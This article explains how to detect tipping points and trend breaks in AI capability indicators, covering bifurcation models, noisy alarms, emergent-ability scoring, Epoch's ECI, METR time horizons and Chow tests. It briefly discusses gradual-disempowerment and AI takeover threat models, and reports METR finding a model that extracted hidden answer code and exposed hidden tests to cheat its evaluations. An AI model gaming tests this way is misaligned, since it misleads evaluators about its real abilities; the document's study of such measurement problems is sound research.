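# Detecting tipping points in gradually changing AI capability and safety indicators

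## What counts as a tipping point, and when there is no single trigger

A tipping point is a value of some slowly changing condition beyond which a system's own feedback carries it into a different state. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) traces the term to sociology, and to observations of abrupt social change in which small disturbances had disproportionately large effects. Climate scientists and ecologists later gave the idea a mathematical form, and they now look for tipping points in ice sheets, forests, lakes and coral reefs. Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers also use the term. They are concerned with AI systems that improve a little with each release, and with societies that hand those systems a little more work each year. They want to know whether there is a point after which the course of events changes permanently, and whether anyone could detect it in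 advance.

Any answer has to come largely from indicators, which are quantities that people measure repeatedly to track a system. Examples include AI models' scores on a fixed set of problems, the share of test conversations in which a model breaks a safety rule, and the share of national income that goes to wages. A threshold may exist even when an indicator changes smoothly, and an obvious kink may have a mundane explanation.

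### Four meanings of the term

People use "tipping point" for at least four different things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

A true tipping point involves feedback, meaning that a change in the system produces more of the same change. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* credits the climate scientist Timothy Lenton and co-authors with formally defining a tipping point as the critical value of a control parameter beyond which a tiny disturbance significantly alters the system's state within a stated observation time. To show that one exists, researchers need evidence that the feedback is present and that it outgrows whatever opposes it. The best evidence is a system that rests in two different states under identical conditions, or one that fails to return to its earlier state when the earlier conditions are restored. A steep curve is weak evidence, since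 a strong push from outside also makes curves steep.

A trend break is a date at which the level or slope of an indicator's trend changes, whatever the cause. Suppose an index of AI capability gains 8 points a year until one spring and 15 points a year afterwards. To count this as a break, analysts must show that a trend with a break fits the data better than an unbroken one, by more than chance would explain. This test does not show why the trend changed. Companies may have doubled their spending, or the testers may have changed the questions.

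A sudden onset is the appearance of an ability or behaviour over a narrow range of training time or model scale. For example, a model might fail to multiply three-digit numbers at one training checkpoint and succeed at the next. To show that an onset is sudden, researchers need measurements close enough together to locate that narrow range. They also need to check that the model itself changed abruptly, because all-or-nothing scoring can make gradual improvement look like a jump.

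A set threshold is a value that people choose as the trigger for action, whether or not the system changes there. Speed limits are set thresholds, and so are the capability levels in AI companies' safety policies. A limit of 50 kilometres an hour doesn't require proof that roads become deadly at exactly that speed. A set threshold does need an argument about the consequences of acting too early or too late, and a measurement accurate enough to show whether a value is above or below it.

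### The simplest equation

The standard case of a true tipping point is the saddle-node bifurcation. (A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of a system's resting states as some condition varies.) Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals*, call it the prototypical example, and systems that contain one all behave alike near the critical value. The shortest equation for it is

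dx/dt = m − x²

where x is the state of the system, t is time and m is the slowly changing condition, which serves here as a safety margin. When m is positive, x stops changing at two values, √m and −√m. Just above √m the right-hand side is negative and x falls; just below, it is positive and x rises. The system therefore returns to √m from either side, which makes √m the stable state. At −√m the directions reverse. A system that slips below −√m keeps falling, and the further it falls the faster it goes, which is the feedback in the definition.

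If the system is a small distance u from its stable state, then x = √m + u and du/dt = m − (√m + u)² = −2√m·u − u². The u² term is negligible for small u, so the disturbance shrinks at the rate 2√m, which is the system's speed of recovery.

| Margin m | Stable state √m | Recovery rate 2√m | Time for a small disturbance to shrink to 37% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
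| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5 |
| below 0 | none | none | no recovery |

Recovery gets slower with each row of the last column. This is called critical slowing down, and most attempts at early warning rely on it. The recovery rate, 2√m, also happens to equal the distance from the stable state to the edge at −√m, so the largest push the system can survive shrinks as recovery slows.

Nearly all of the margin can disappear while the system still looks healthy. As m falls from 4 to 0.01, the stable state drifts from 2 to 0.1. A further drop of 0.02 leaves no stable state at all. Even then the collapse is slow. At m = −0.01, x takes about 22 time units to fall from 0.1 to −0.5, so a system can cross a true tipping point without a break in the trend that day. If someone restores m to 0.25 within that time, the system climbs back to 0.5. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues,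 2026) calls such an escape a safe overshoot and warns that a significant delay may separate the crossing of a threshold from its effects. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that quick action could rescue a coral reef that has in effect already tipped.

The equation has no stable state for x to settle into after the collapse. Clarke and colleagues use a slightly longer one which, without its noise and timescale terms, reads dx/dt = x − x³/3 − c. At c = 0, it has an upper stable state at about x = 1.73. As c rises, this state moves down until it vanishes at x = 1 when c reaches 2/3, and x then drops to a lower stable state at −2. Reducing c to 0.6, or even to 0, does not return x to the upper state. The lower state persists until c falls to −2/3, where x jumps up again. When c is between −2/3 and 2/3, the system has two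 stable states, and which one it occupies depends on its history.

This dependence on history is hysteresis. Savanna and forest, a well-known example in the review by Hastings and colleagues, can each persist in the same climate. Hysteresis also suggests the most direct test for a true tipping point, which is to reverse the condition and see whether the system switches back at the same value where it first switched. Researchers can sometimes run this test on an AI model in training, but not on an economy.

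### Slow drift, noise and speed

*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three ways a system can tip, including a shrinking margin. Each can cause tipping on its own.

In bifurcation-induced tipping, or B-tipping, the condition drifts slowly past its critical value and the stable state disappears. For example, a book pushed little by little over the edge of a desk stays put until its centre of mass passes the edge, then falls. The table above shows this kind of tipping.

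Noise can tip a system even when its conditions have not changed. A bottle stands on the table of a moving train for two hours, and then an unlucky run of jolts knocks it over. In the equation, m stays at 1 while random knocks together push x down by more than 2 units, to below −1. Hastings and colleagues note that this is more likely the closer the system is to the critical value. But if the margin was constant, there was no earlier trend to detect.

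A system can also tip because conditions change too fast. A tall carton on a trolley crosses a room safely if the trolley moves off gently but falls over if someone yanks it, even though the carton would stand at every spot along the way. The equation can represent this if the whole landscape moves: dx/dt = m − (x − s)², where s increases at a steady speed r. Measured from the moving point, with y = x − s, this becomes dy/dt = (m − r) − y², so the speed is subtracted from the margin m. With m = 1 and r = 0.5, the system keeps up but trails, settling 0.71 above s instead of 1. With r above 1, it can't keep up, even though a stable state exists for every fixed value of s. Ashwin and colleagues derive the same critical speed, equal to the margin, for a system that starts in its stable state.

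The distinction matters in practice because a limit on how far a condition may change does not protect a system that tips when the condition changes too fast. Ashwin and colleagues point out that the kinds of tipping also mix in real systems. Drift reduces the margin until an ordinary fluctuation is enough to tip the system.

### Why the last step is not the cause

If m in the first equation starts at 1 and falls in equal steps of 0.03, it reaches 0.01 after 33 steps, and the system still has a stable state. The 34th step takes m to −0.02, and the stable state disappears. That step is the same size as the 33 before it, and if any one of those had been left out, the system would have survived the last. The total decrease in m therefore explains the crossing, and the final step explains only its timing.

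Noise makes it even harder to identify a single trigger. At m = 1, the system recovers quickly from a sudden push of 0.3, but at m = 0.01 the same push tips it. Investigators will find the push afterwards and may well call it the trigger, even though pushes of that size may have been occurring for years. *Setting up the physical principles of resilience* (2026) describes this gradual loss of resilience as creeping change, with examples ranging from habitat fragmentation and pesticide resistance to growing inequality.

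Sometimes the last event is large enough to be called the cause. A push of more than 4 units, for example, tips the system even at m = 4, when its margin is intact. So it is useful to compare the size of the final event with the size of the disturbances that the system used to absorb.

### Accumulation as a claim about AI

Most writing on catastrophic AI risk imagines a sudden event, typically a superintelligent system escaping human control. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative one, in which AI causes a long series of smaller disruptions. Together these weaken societies' resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which they cannot recover. In the paper's example, set in 2040, years of AI-driven manipulation, security breaches, mass surveillance, job losses and rights infringements have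 left institutions fragile. A cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents, followed by market crashes, unrest and wars.

Kasirzadeh calls that attack the tipping point. In the terms used above, the attack is the trigger, and the tipping point is the degree of fragility at which societies can no longer absorb such an attack. Her paper gives no value for this threshold. In one footnote, she lists considerations for setting critical thresholds (risk assessment, historical precedent, expert consensus, regular monitoring) and leaves their evaluation to other work. In another, she lists the search for early warning signals as an open question.

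*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over economies, cultures and states without any single transformative advance in AI, through individuals and institutions merely following local incentives. In its account, these systems serve human interests for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems have always needed human labour and thought. That need gives people leverage even when they aren't exercising it. For example, a government that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers cannot ignore them entirely. As AI replaces human work, this leverage weakens, and then so does people's deliberate control. Changes in one system also drive changes in others, for instance when companies that profit from automation spend some of the profit on lobbying for more. *Dimensional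 Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes gradual loss of control as having no single agent and no single defining event.

Kulveit and colleagues propose several indicators. One is labour's share of United States output, which they note has stayed near 60% for over a century. They would also track AI's own share of output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the proportion of widely consumed content that humans create. But they leave "key thresholds or tipping points" as a research question and give no number for them. They also illustrate how an indicator could mislead. In a simplified model of automation, wages first rise and then collapse before AI has taken over every task, so someone who tracked only wages would see improvement for much of the transition.

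In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* and Kasirzadeh's paper rely exclusively on feedback that reinforces the risk and overlook feedback that would restrain it. He expects conflict and organised resistance, as with the Luddites' machine-breaking in 1811–1812 or the screenwriters' demands for rules on AI in 2023, and he thinks the path could branch or reverse as a result. His objection is somewhat too strong, since *Gradual Disempowerment* discusses voters, consumers and the threat of revolt as restraining forces, and Kasirzadeh writes of a declining capacity for self-correction. In both accounts, though, the restraints mostly weaken as AI spreads, whereas Jedlička expects some of them to grow in response. His historical cases do not settle the disagreement, since he concedes that the direct impact of the early machine-breakers was often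 short-lived.

This disagreement matters because a tipping point exists only if displacement grows faster than resistance, so that the feedback runs away. If resistance grows faster, society settles at some new level of AI use. None of the three papers estimates the two rates, so the case for a tipping point here rests on argument. A narrower loop, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems, raises the same problem but is closer to being measurable.

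### Unknown thresholds and vague ones

"Nobody knows where the threshold is" can mean two things. One is that the threshold is a fact about the system that observers don't know. In the first equation, for example, the stable state vanishes at m = 0 whatever anyone believes, even if no observer can see m. Much of climate science is in this position. Clarke and colleagues report large uncertainty about how much warming would tip particular parts of the Earth system, and that models disagree on whether some of them can tip at all. Better data can narrow such uncertainty. The threshold is still a fact about the system when it is not a single value. A large system may pass through a series of intermediate tipping points, and one that fluctuates chaotically may have a range of critical values, each with its own probability.

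Other thresholds are vague. If you remove grains from a heap of sand one at a time, there is no particular grain whose removal stops it from being a heap, because the word "heap" is imprecise. Some philosophers hold that an exact boundary exists but that nobody can ever know it. Even if they are right, counting grains would not reveal it. "Meaningful human influence" is vague in the same way. Most people would agree that it exists in an economy where human work earns 60% of all income, and many would doubt it in one where human work earns nothing and machines make the decisions. No study of the economy will find an exact share of income, such as 23%, at which it ends.

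Any exact threshold in a vague range is a convention, like a voting age of 18. A good one is easy to measure and leaves time to act, and people can agree on it before they know whom it will inconvenience.

*Gradual Disempowerment* leaves open the question of when human influence becomes "critically compromised", which involves both problems. There may be a level of automation past which each loss of influence leads to further loss. If so, that threshold is unknown, and researchers could look for it. But how little influence counts as compromised is vague, and somebody has to decide it.

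### Reading a noisy indicator

Even when a threshold is sharp, observers have only imperfect measurements of it. An indicator's trend is the part of its movement that persists from one reading to the next. Noise is the scatter around that trend, from, for example, the choice of test questions, randomness in a model's answers and grading errors.

Suppose a monthly test score has a constant true level of 50, and each reading includes independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. The people in charge raise an alarm whenever a reading exceeds a chosen threshold. A false alarm occurs when noise alone pushes a reading over that threshold. If the true level then rises to 52 and stays there, the alarm rule's power is the probability that it detects a change of this size, and the detection delay is the time from the change to the alarm.

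| Alarm line | Chance of a false alarm within a year | Power of one reading against a 2-point rise | Average detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 24% | 16% | about 6 months |
| 56 | 1.6% | 2.3% | about 44 months |

Raising the line by 2 points nearly eliminates false alarms but lengthens the delay from half a year to more than three and a half years. Larger changes are easier to catch. For a 4-point rise, the average delay is 2 months with the lower line and about 6 months with the higher one. Rules that pool several readings improve on these figures, but they involve the same trade-off between false alarms and delay.

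Which line is better depends on what people do after an alarm. Du Plessis and colleagues point out that if an action can help and has no downside, people should take it without waiting for a warning. If acting has serious downsides, they have to weigh needless action, and the credibility it would lose them, against the damage from a missed event. Du Plessis and colleagues also argue that nobody can assess the skill of a prediction that has no timescale. The prediction that a system is approaching a tipping point can never turn out wrong unless it includes a deadline, such as "within five years".

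## Choosing the indicator and the scale it is plotted on

Researchers must choose what to measure and what scale to plot it on before they can look for a trend break in AI capability. These choices can create an apparent break where models improved steadily, or hide a real one. A ten-step task can illustrate both effects.

Suppose a model must get ten steps right to complete a task, has the same chance p of getting each one right, and can't repair a mistake. If mistakes at different steps are independent, the model completes the task with probability p¹⁰. It completes a task of n = ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps half the time, since pⁿ is one half at that length.

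| Per-step accuracy | Average steps right out of 10 | Chance of all 10 right | Steps in a task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 0.11 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.35 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 | 69 |

If these four models came out a year apart, an analyst who measured the share of correct steps would see progress slow down, with gains of 1, 0.5 and 0.4 percentage points. One who measured the share of completed tasks would see gains of 24, 25 and 31 percentage points, a slight acceleration. Task length would double, double again and then grow fivefold. All three measurements are correct, but whether progress appears to speed up depends on which one the analyst uses.

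The effect is larger for longer tasks. Over 100 steps, raising per-step accuracy from 0.95 to 0.99 increases the success rate from 0.6% to 37%. Real systems catch and repair some of their errors, so the formula only roughly predicts their success rates.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

This arithmetic underlies a long dispute about whether abilities appear suddenly as AI models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and lists dozens of examples. In one, small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on problems such as three-digit addition, but accuracy rose steeply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Wei and colleagues accepted that all-or-nothing marking could disguise gradual gains, but doubted that it explained everything,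 because they also saw jumps on classification tasks, which have no chain of steps.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that scoring explained most of the apparent sudden jumps in ability. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the jump became a steady improvement. More test questions showed that even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 language tasks, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model ranks the right option first. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them all or nothing.

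Wei replied in a blog post that exact match measures what people want from arithmetic, because only the right answer is useful. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) sorted models by their error at predicting text instead of by size. On several tasks, performance stayed at chance until that error fell below a certain level. This also happened with continuous scoring.

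By 2025 researchers were looking for explanations of sudden jumps in capability beyond "real" and "mirage". In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained many copies of small models that differed only in their random starting values. On some tasks the copies split into those that had learned the task and those that hadn't. The share that learned rose smoothly with model size, but anyone who trained only one copy at each size could still see a jump. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt found that jumps gradually fade as researchers train the models on the kind of task in the test. In 2026 the debate spread from single tasks to indices that summarise many tasks, where it remains unresolved.

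The metric argument explains how smooth improvement can produce a steep curve, and it can be checked by marking the same answers again with partial credit. It does not explain the jumps that survive this check. A steep curve can also be dangerous even when the underlying improvement is smooth. If a cyberattack fails unless all ten steps work, defenders will still face the rise in its success rate from 11% to 90%, however smoothly the steps improved. A curve that looks smooth in hindsight may also have been impossible to predict.

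### How Epoch AI builds its index

Even a sensibly scored benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) makes a poor long-run indicator. As the research organisation Epoch AI points out, bad and very bad models both score 0%, and good and very good models both score 100%. A benchmark is useful only between these extremes, and Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* says that benchmarks tend to saturate, meaning that models reach the top of the range, within one to three years.

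The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks, 41 in Epoch AI's own description, into a single scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty (the ability at which a model would score 50%), and the slope α is how quickly scores rise as ability passes D. If a benchmark has a slope of 1 and model ability rises by one unit a year, from three units below the benchmark's difficulty to three above, the yearly scores are 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. On a chart, progress appears to speed up sharply and then stall, although ability rose by the same amount every year.

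A computer estimates C, D and α by searching for the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones, with a mild penalty on extreme values. Ho and colleagues had 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairs. The fit can still compare two models that never took the same test if each shares a test with a third model.

The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves all predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The published ECI uses another zero and unit and puts GPT-5 at about 150. Saying that GPT-5 is 66% more capable than GPT-4 is therefore meaningless, since adding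 10 to every ability and difficulty would cut that figure to 9%. The relative sizes of gaps between models don't depend on the zero or unit, so within a given fit, o1-mini always lies about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

Ability estimates get worse when few benchmarks are hard enough, because the curve is nearly flat at the top. With a slope of 1, one percentage point of noise moves the estimate by 0.04 units if the model scores 50%, but by about half a unit if it scores 98%. Ho and colleagues found that record-setting models, which score higher than every earlier model, gained about 0.55 units a year. That point of noise therefore equals about four weeks of progress in the middle of the curve and nearly a year near the top. When a new model scores close to 100% on most benchmarks, its ECI depends on the few where it scores lower. The difficulty of those few is also uncertain because hardly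 any model has done well on them, and Ho and colleagues suspect that their fit overestimates it.

More questions make a test more precise, but designers also have to choose which difficulty levels the questions cover. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the trade-off for a test of 1,000 questions. The test is precise over a narrow range of ability if the questions are about equally hard, but covers a wider range with more noise at each level if their difficulty varies widely.

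The formula also relies on a single number to describe each model. That works fairly well on average, but Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Adding several hard coding tests to the index could therefore raise the index scores of models that are good at code without any change in the models.

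### How METR estimates time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures task difficulty in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to two hours of human work. The model is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

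METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled contractors attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length. The AI model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. In symbols:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂h − log₂t)))

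Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's horizon, and β describes how fast success falls as tasks get longer. For example, with a horizon of two hours and β = 0.6, the curve gives 65% success on one-hour tasks and 35% on four-hour tasks. The same model's 80% horizon is only 24 minutes. The curve averages over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

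The formula uses logarithms because human times range so widely, and charts of the horizon usually use a logarithmic axis too. On that axis every doubling has the same height, so steady doubling gives a straight line, and a trend break means the doubling time has changed. On a linear axis, even steady doubling appears to take off in the last few months, wherever the chart ends.

Equal steps on the logarithmic axis may still not be equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with log time. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and was close to linear in log time elsewhere. A model's horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. If models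 improved at a constant pace, their horizons would rise quickly from 2 to 30 minutes, and progress would then seem to slow.

METR has too few long tasks to measure the longest time horizons reliably. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but within weeks METR's *February 2026 progress report* called the enlarged suite nearly saturated. When a model completes most of even the longest tasks, the point of 50% success lies near or beyond the end of the data, and its position depends on the shape of the fitted curve. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. Small analytical choices had already begun to affect the estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons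 by up to 20% and affected earlier models less, so such a correction can change the slope of the trend as well as its level.

METR has since extended the range in a November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including some that require judgement. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites press reports that the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The 16-hour warning applies to the older suite, whose estimates above 16 hours remain doubtful.

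### Capability has no natural unit

The same progress can look very different on the ECI and the time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that the horizon in minutes is approximately e^(3.69C − 4.58), where C is a model's ability score, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). If ability starts at GPT-4's 1.60 and rises by 0.55 a year, it follows a straight line through 2.15, 2.70 and 3.25, while the horizon grows exponentially from 4 minutes to 29 minutes, 3.6 hours and 28 hours.

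Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that neither the linear nor the accelerating picture of progress is the true one. Either claim needs a scale on which each unit is the same amount of "better", as each degree Celsius is the same amount of "hotter". Test scores give an order but not the size of the gaps. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but we wouldn't call them 50% better.

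Lewis says that the S-curve used to calculate the ECI determines the distances between models' scores. By assumption, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark takes the same gain in ability as going from 50% to 73%. Other curves fit the data about equally well and would space the models differently. He grants that the choice of curve affects the details more than the broad trend. He worries more that people design benchmarks to separate the models of their day, so the benchmarks change along with the abilities they measure.

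The time horizon has a true zero and a familiar unit, but Lewis also questions whether capability is proportional to it. If it were, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. He suggests that the horizon may be growing exponentially because the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them. In that case, the logarithm of the horizon would track ability more closely, and the seemingly exponential progress would be roughly linear.

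Lewis accepts that some scales are better than others, and that capability is closer to linear in the ECI than in the ECI raised to the 250th power, for example. He would still rather track concrete outcomes, such as security incidents or spending, where they exist. These can follow a different trend from test scores. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites OpenAI's data on its own research work, where the length of task completed at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolating METR's chart would suggest.

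### Why a change of slope can still be informative

Lewis reports that Epoch AI says the ECI is linear in capability, or at least in how impressive models seem, and that a change in its trend means progress has really sped up or slowed down. Linearity is hard to prove, but a change in trend can reflect a real change in the pace of progress even if the ECI is not linear.

A smooth change of scale can bend a trend gradually, but it can't produce a sharp corner. If a chart plots a smooth function f(C) of ability C, its slope is f′(C) × dC/dt by the chain rule. C is almost the same just before and just after a break, so f′(C) is too, and it cancels in the ratio of the two slopes. If ability suddenly starts to rise twice as fast, the slope doubles at that date whether the chart shows the ECI, the time horizon in hours or the logarithm of the time horizon.

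This reply has two limits. Analysts need months or years of data on each side of a break, and f′(C) may change a good deal over that time. The scale must also be smooth, but one made by joining different tests may have a corner of its own where they join.

Lewis suspects that such a seam caused the 2024 acceleration that Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found in three of four indicators. Many new reasoning benchmarks appeared around the same time as the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In Lewis's analysis of the ECI data, benchmarks from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, so they spread models further apart. METR's suite has a similar seam about a quarter of the way up, where very short tasks give way to longer ones. If two indicators have seams in matching places, both could show the same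 false break. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, because the newer benchmarks could have steeper slopes even if the fit handled them correctly.

Comparing developers can help show whether a bend in a capability trend comes from the scale or from an actual change, such as a new training method. A bend caused by the scale would appear at a particular score, which leading companies would reach before the others. An actual change should bend their trends at about the same date but at different scores. The comparison is imperfect because new methods take time to spread, but it doesn't require agreement on what a unit of capability is.

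### Changes in the test and in how models meet it

An indicator can also jump because of contamination, which occurs when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data and the model can recall what it should have to work out. If several developers train on the same leaked set, their scores may rise together and look like a trend break. Training on similar questions is legitimate, but it can also raise scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that it can explain much of one model family's apparent lead over another.

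Models can also find answers during the test. METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer to one task, and added code to its submissions to reveal the hidden tests in another. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts, so a trend that includes such a model partly reflects those choices.

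The test harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs the tasks, can also shift an indicator, because a better harness raises scores even when the model hasn't changed. Some of the benchmark results behind the ECI come from outside sources that used different harnesses for different models. METR faced this problem when it moved to new software for Time Horizon 1.1, and it re-estimated 14 models on the new suite and software. This kind of overlap is the best protection against a false break where the old and new results meet, because if only new models are run on the new test, a jump could come from either the models or the test.

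### Plotting only the record-setters

Charts of AI progress often show only record-setting models. This keeps small, cheap models from lowering a trend meant to describe the best available, but it also selects for lucky measurements. Suppose every new model has a true score of 150 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of four models will score about 152 on average, and the best of sixteen about 153.5. If companies went from four releases a year to sixteen, the chart would show a gain even though the models had not improved. The ECI also selects for luck within each model's results. As *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes, Epoch takes each model's best score on each benchmark, so a model that testers have run at several levels of effort has more chances to score high.

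Release timing can distort the apparent trend even without noise. A company that releases one large improvement as five small ones puts five points on the chart instead of one, and a line fitted to the points gives that period more weight. To check for this, Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways. One used only models that set a record, and another only the main numbered releases of three companies. The other two turned the records into daily values, either by carrying the last record forward or by drawing a straight line to the next. Its main conclusions held in all four.

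Missing models can also affect the trend a chart shows. METR tells readers not to treat its chart as a complete record, and after the May 2026 update it still had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Unreleased models are a larger gap. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had estimated its own progress at 1.7 times the earlier pace, and that METR arrived at 1.9 after including models the company had not yet released. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up at Anthropic's Mythos and no lasting change of pace.

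### Tests an indicator should pass

- Mark the same answers with partial credit and all or nothing, and plot them on ordinary and logarithmic axes. If a break appears in only one version, there should be a reason to prefer that version for the decision at hand.
- Check that the newest models still fail a good share of the problems, and that more than a few benchmarks or tasks are hard enough to separate them.
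- After any change to the questions, harness or marking, run some of the old models again so that the two versions overlap.
- Compare scores on published questions with scores on new, private ones, and report the result both with and without suspected cheating.
- Fix the rule for choosing models before looking at the trend, then see whether the break survives a different rule.
- Look for a matching change in something outside the test, such as the work that people actually hand over to the models.

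## Testing past data for a break in trend

Two straight lines fit a set of points at least as well as one, so anyone who looks for a break in trend will nearly always seem to find one. Analysts therefore compare the errors of a one-line fit and a two-line fit to test whether the second line improves the fit by more than chance would. They then adjust for having searched for the break date, examine the residuals, and try other curves that have no break. On the ECI, these further checks reduce overwhelming evidence for a break to much weaker evidence.

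### One line or two

Epoch AI's ECI table of 1 September 2026 contains 18 models that set an overall record, from GPT-4 in March 2023 (126.2 points) to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 (162.5). The record rose by 3.0 points a year between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024). It jumped 6.6 points in the next twelve weeks with o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, and then rose by 15.6 points a year up to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. These rates use only the first and last model of each period, so one unusual score can distort them more than it would a line fitted to all the scores.

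With no break, the score y of a model released at time t is

y = a + bt + e

where a is the starting level, b is the slope and e is the model's distance from the line. With a break at date τ, each side has its own level and slope:

y = a₁ + b₁t + e before τ

y = a₂ + b₂t + e from τ onwards

Least squares finds the levels and slopes that make the sum of the squared distances as small as possible. If that sum is S₁ for one line and S₂ for two, the Chow statistic, which the economist Gregory Chow introduced in 1960, is

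F = [(S₁ − S₂)/2] / [S₂/(n − 4)]

Here n is the number of models. The numerator is the reduction in error from fitting two lines instead of one, divided by two because two lines have two more coefficients than one. The denominator is the error that remains, divided by n − 4 because two lines can fit four models perfectly.

A single line through the 18 records rises 13.6 points a year and has a residual sum of squares of S₁ = 166.7. Two lines split at o1-mini rise 2.3 and 14.2 points a year and have a combined residual sum of squares of S₂ = 19.3. F is therefore (147.4/2)/(19.3/14), or about 53. If there were no break, F would average a little over 1 and exceed 3.7 only 5% of the time. These figures assume that the errors are independent and normally distributed with the same spread throughout, and that the analyst chose the break date without looking at the scores.

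These two lines don't have to meet, so the model allows a jump as well as a change of slope. Some analysts force them to meet, which turns any jump into extra slope. If the lines must meet on 9 April 2024, the slopes become 2.1 and 16.0.

### Correcting for the search

Most analysts don't know the date of a break in advance, so they test every possible date and keep the one with the largest F statistic. Testing many dates makes a false alarm more likely. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

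The table below shows part of such a search on the ECI records, with at least three models on each side of the break. The last column shows the results without GPT-4.

| First model on the second line | Release | F, all 18 models | F without GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 32 | too few models |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 35 | 1.4 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 53 | 7.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 15 | 4.7 |
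| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 3.8 | 5.7 |

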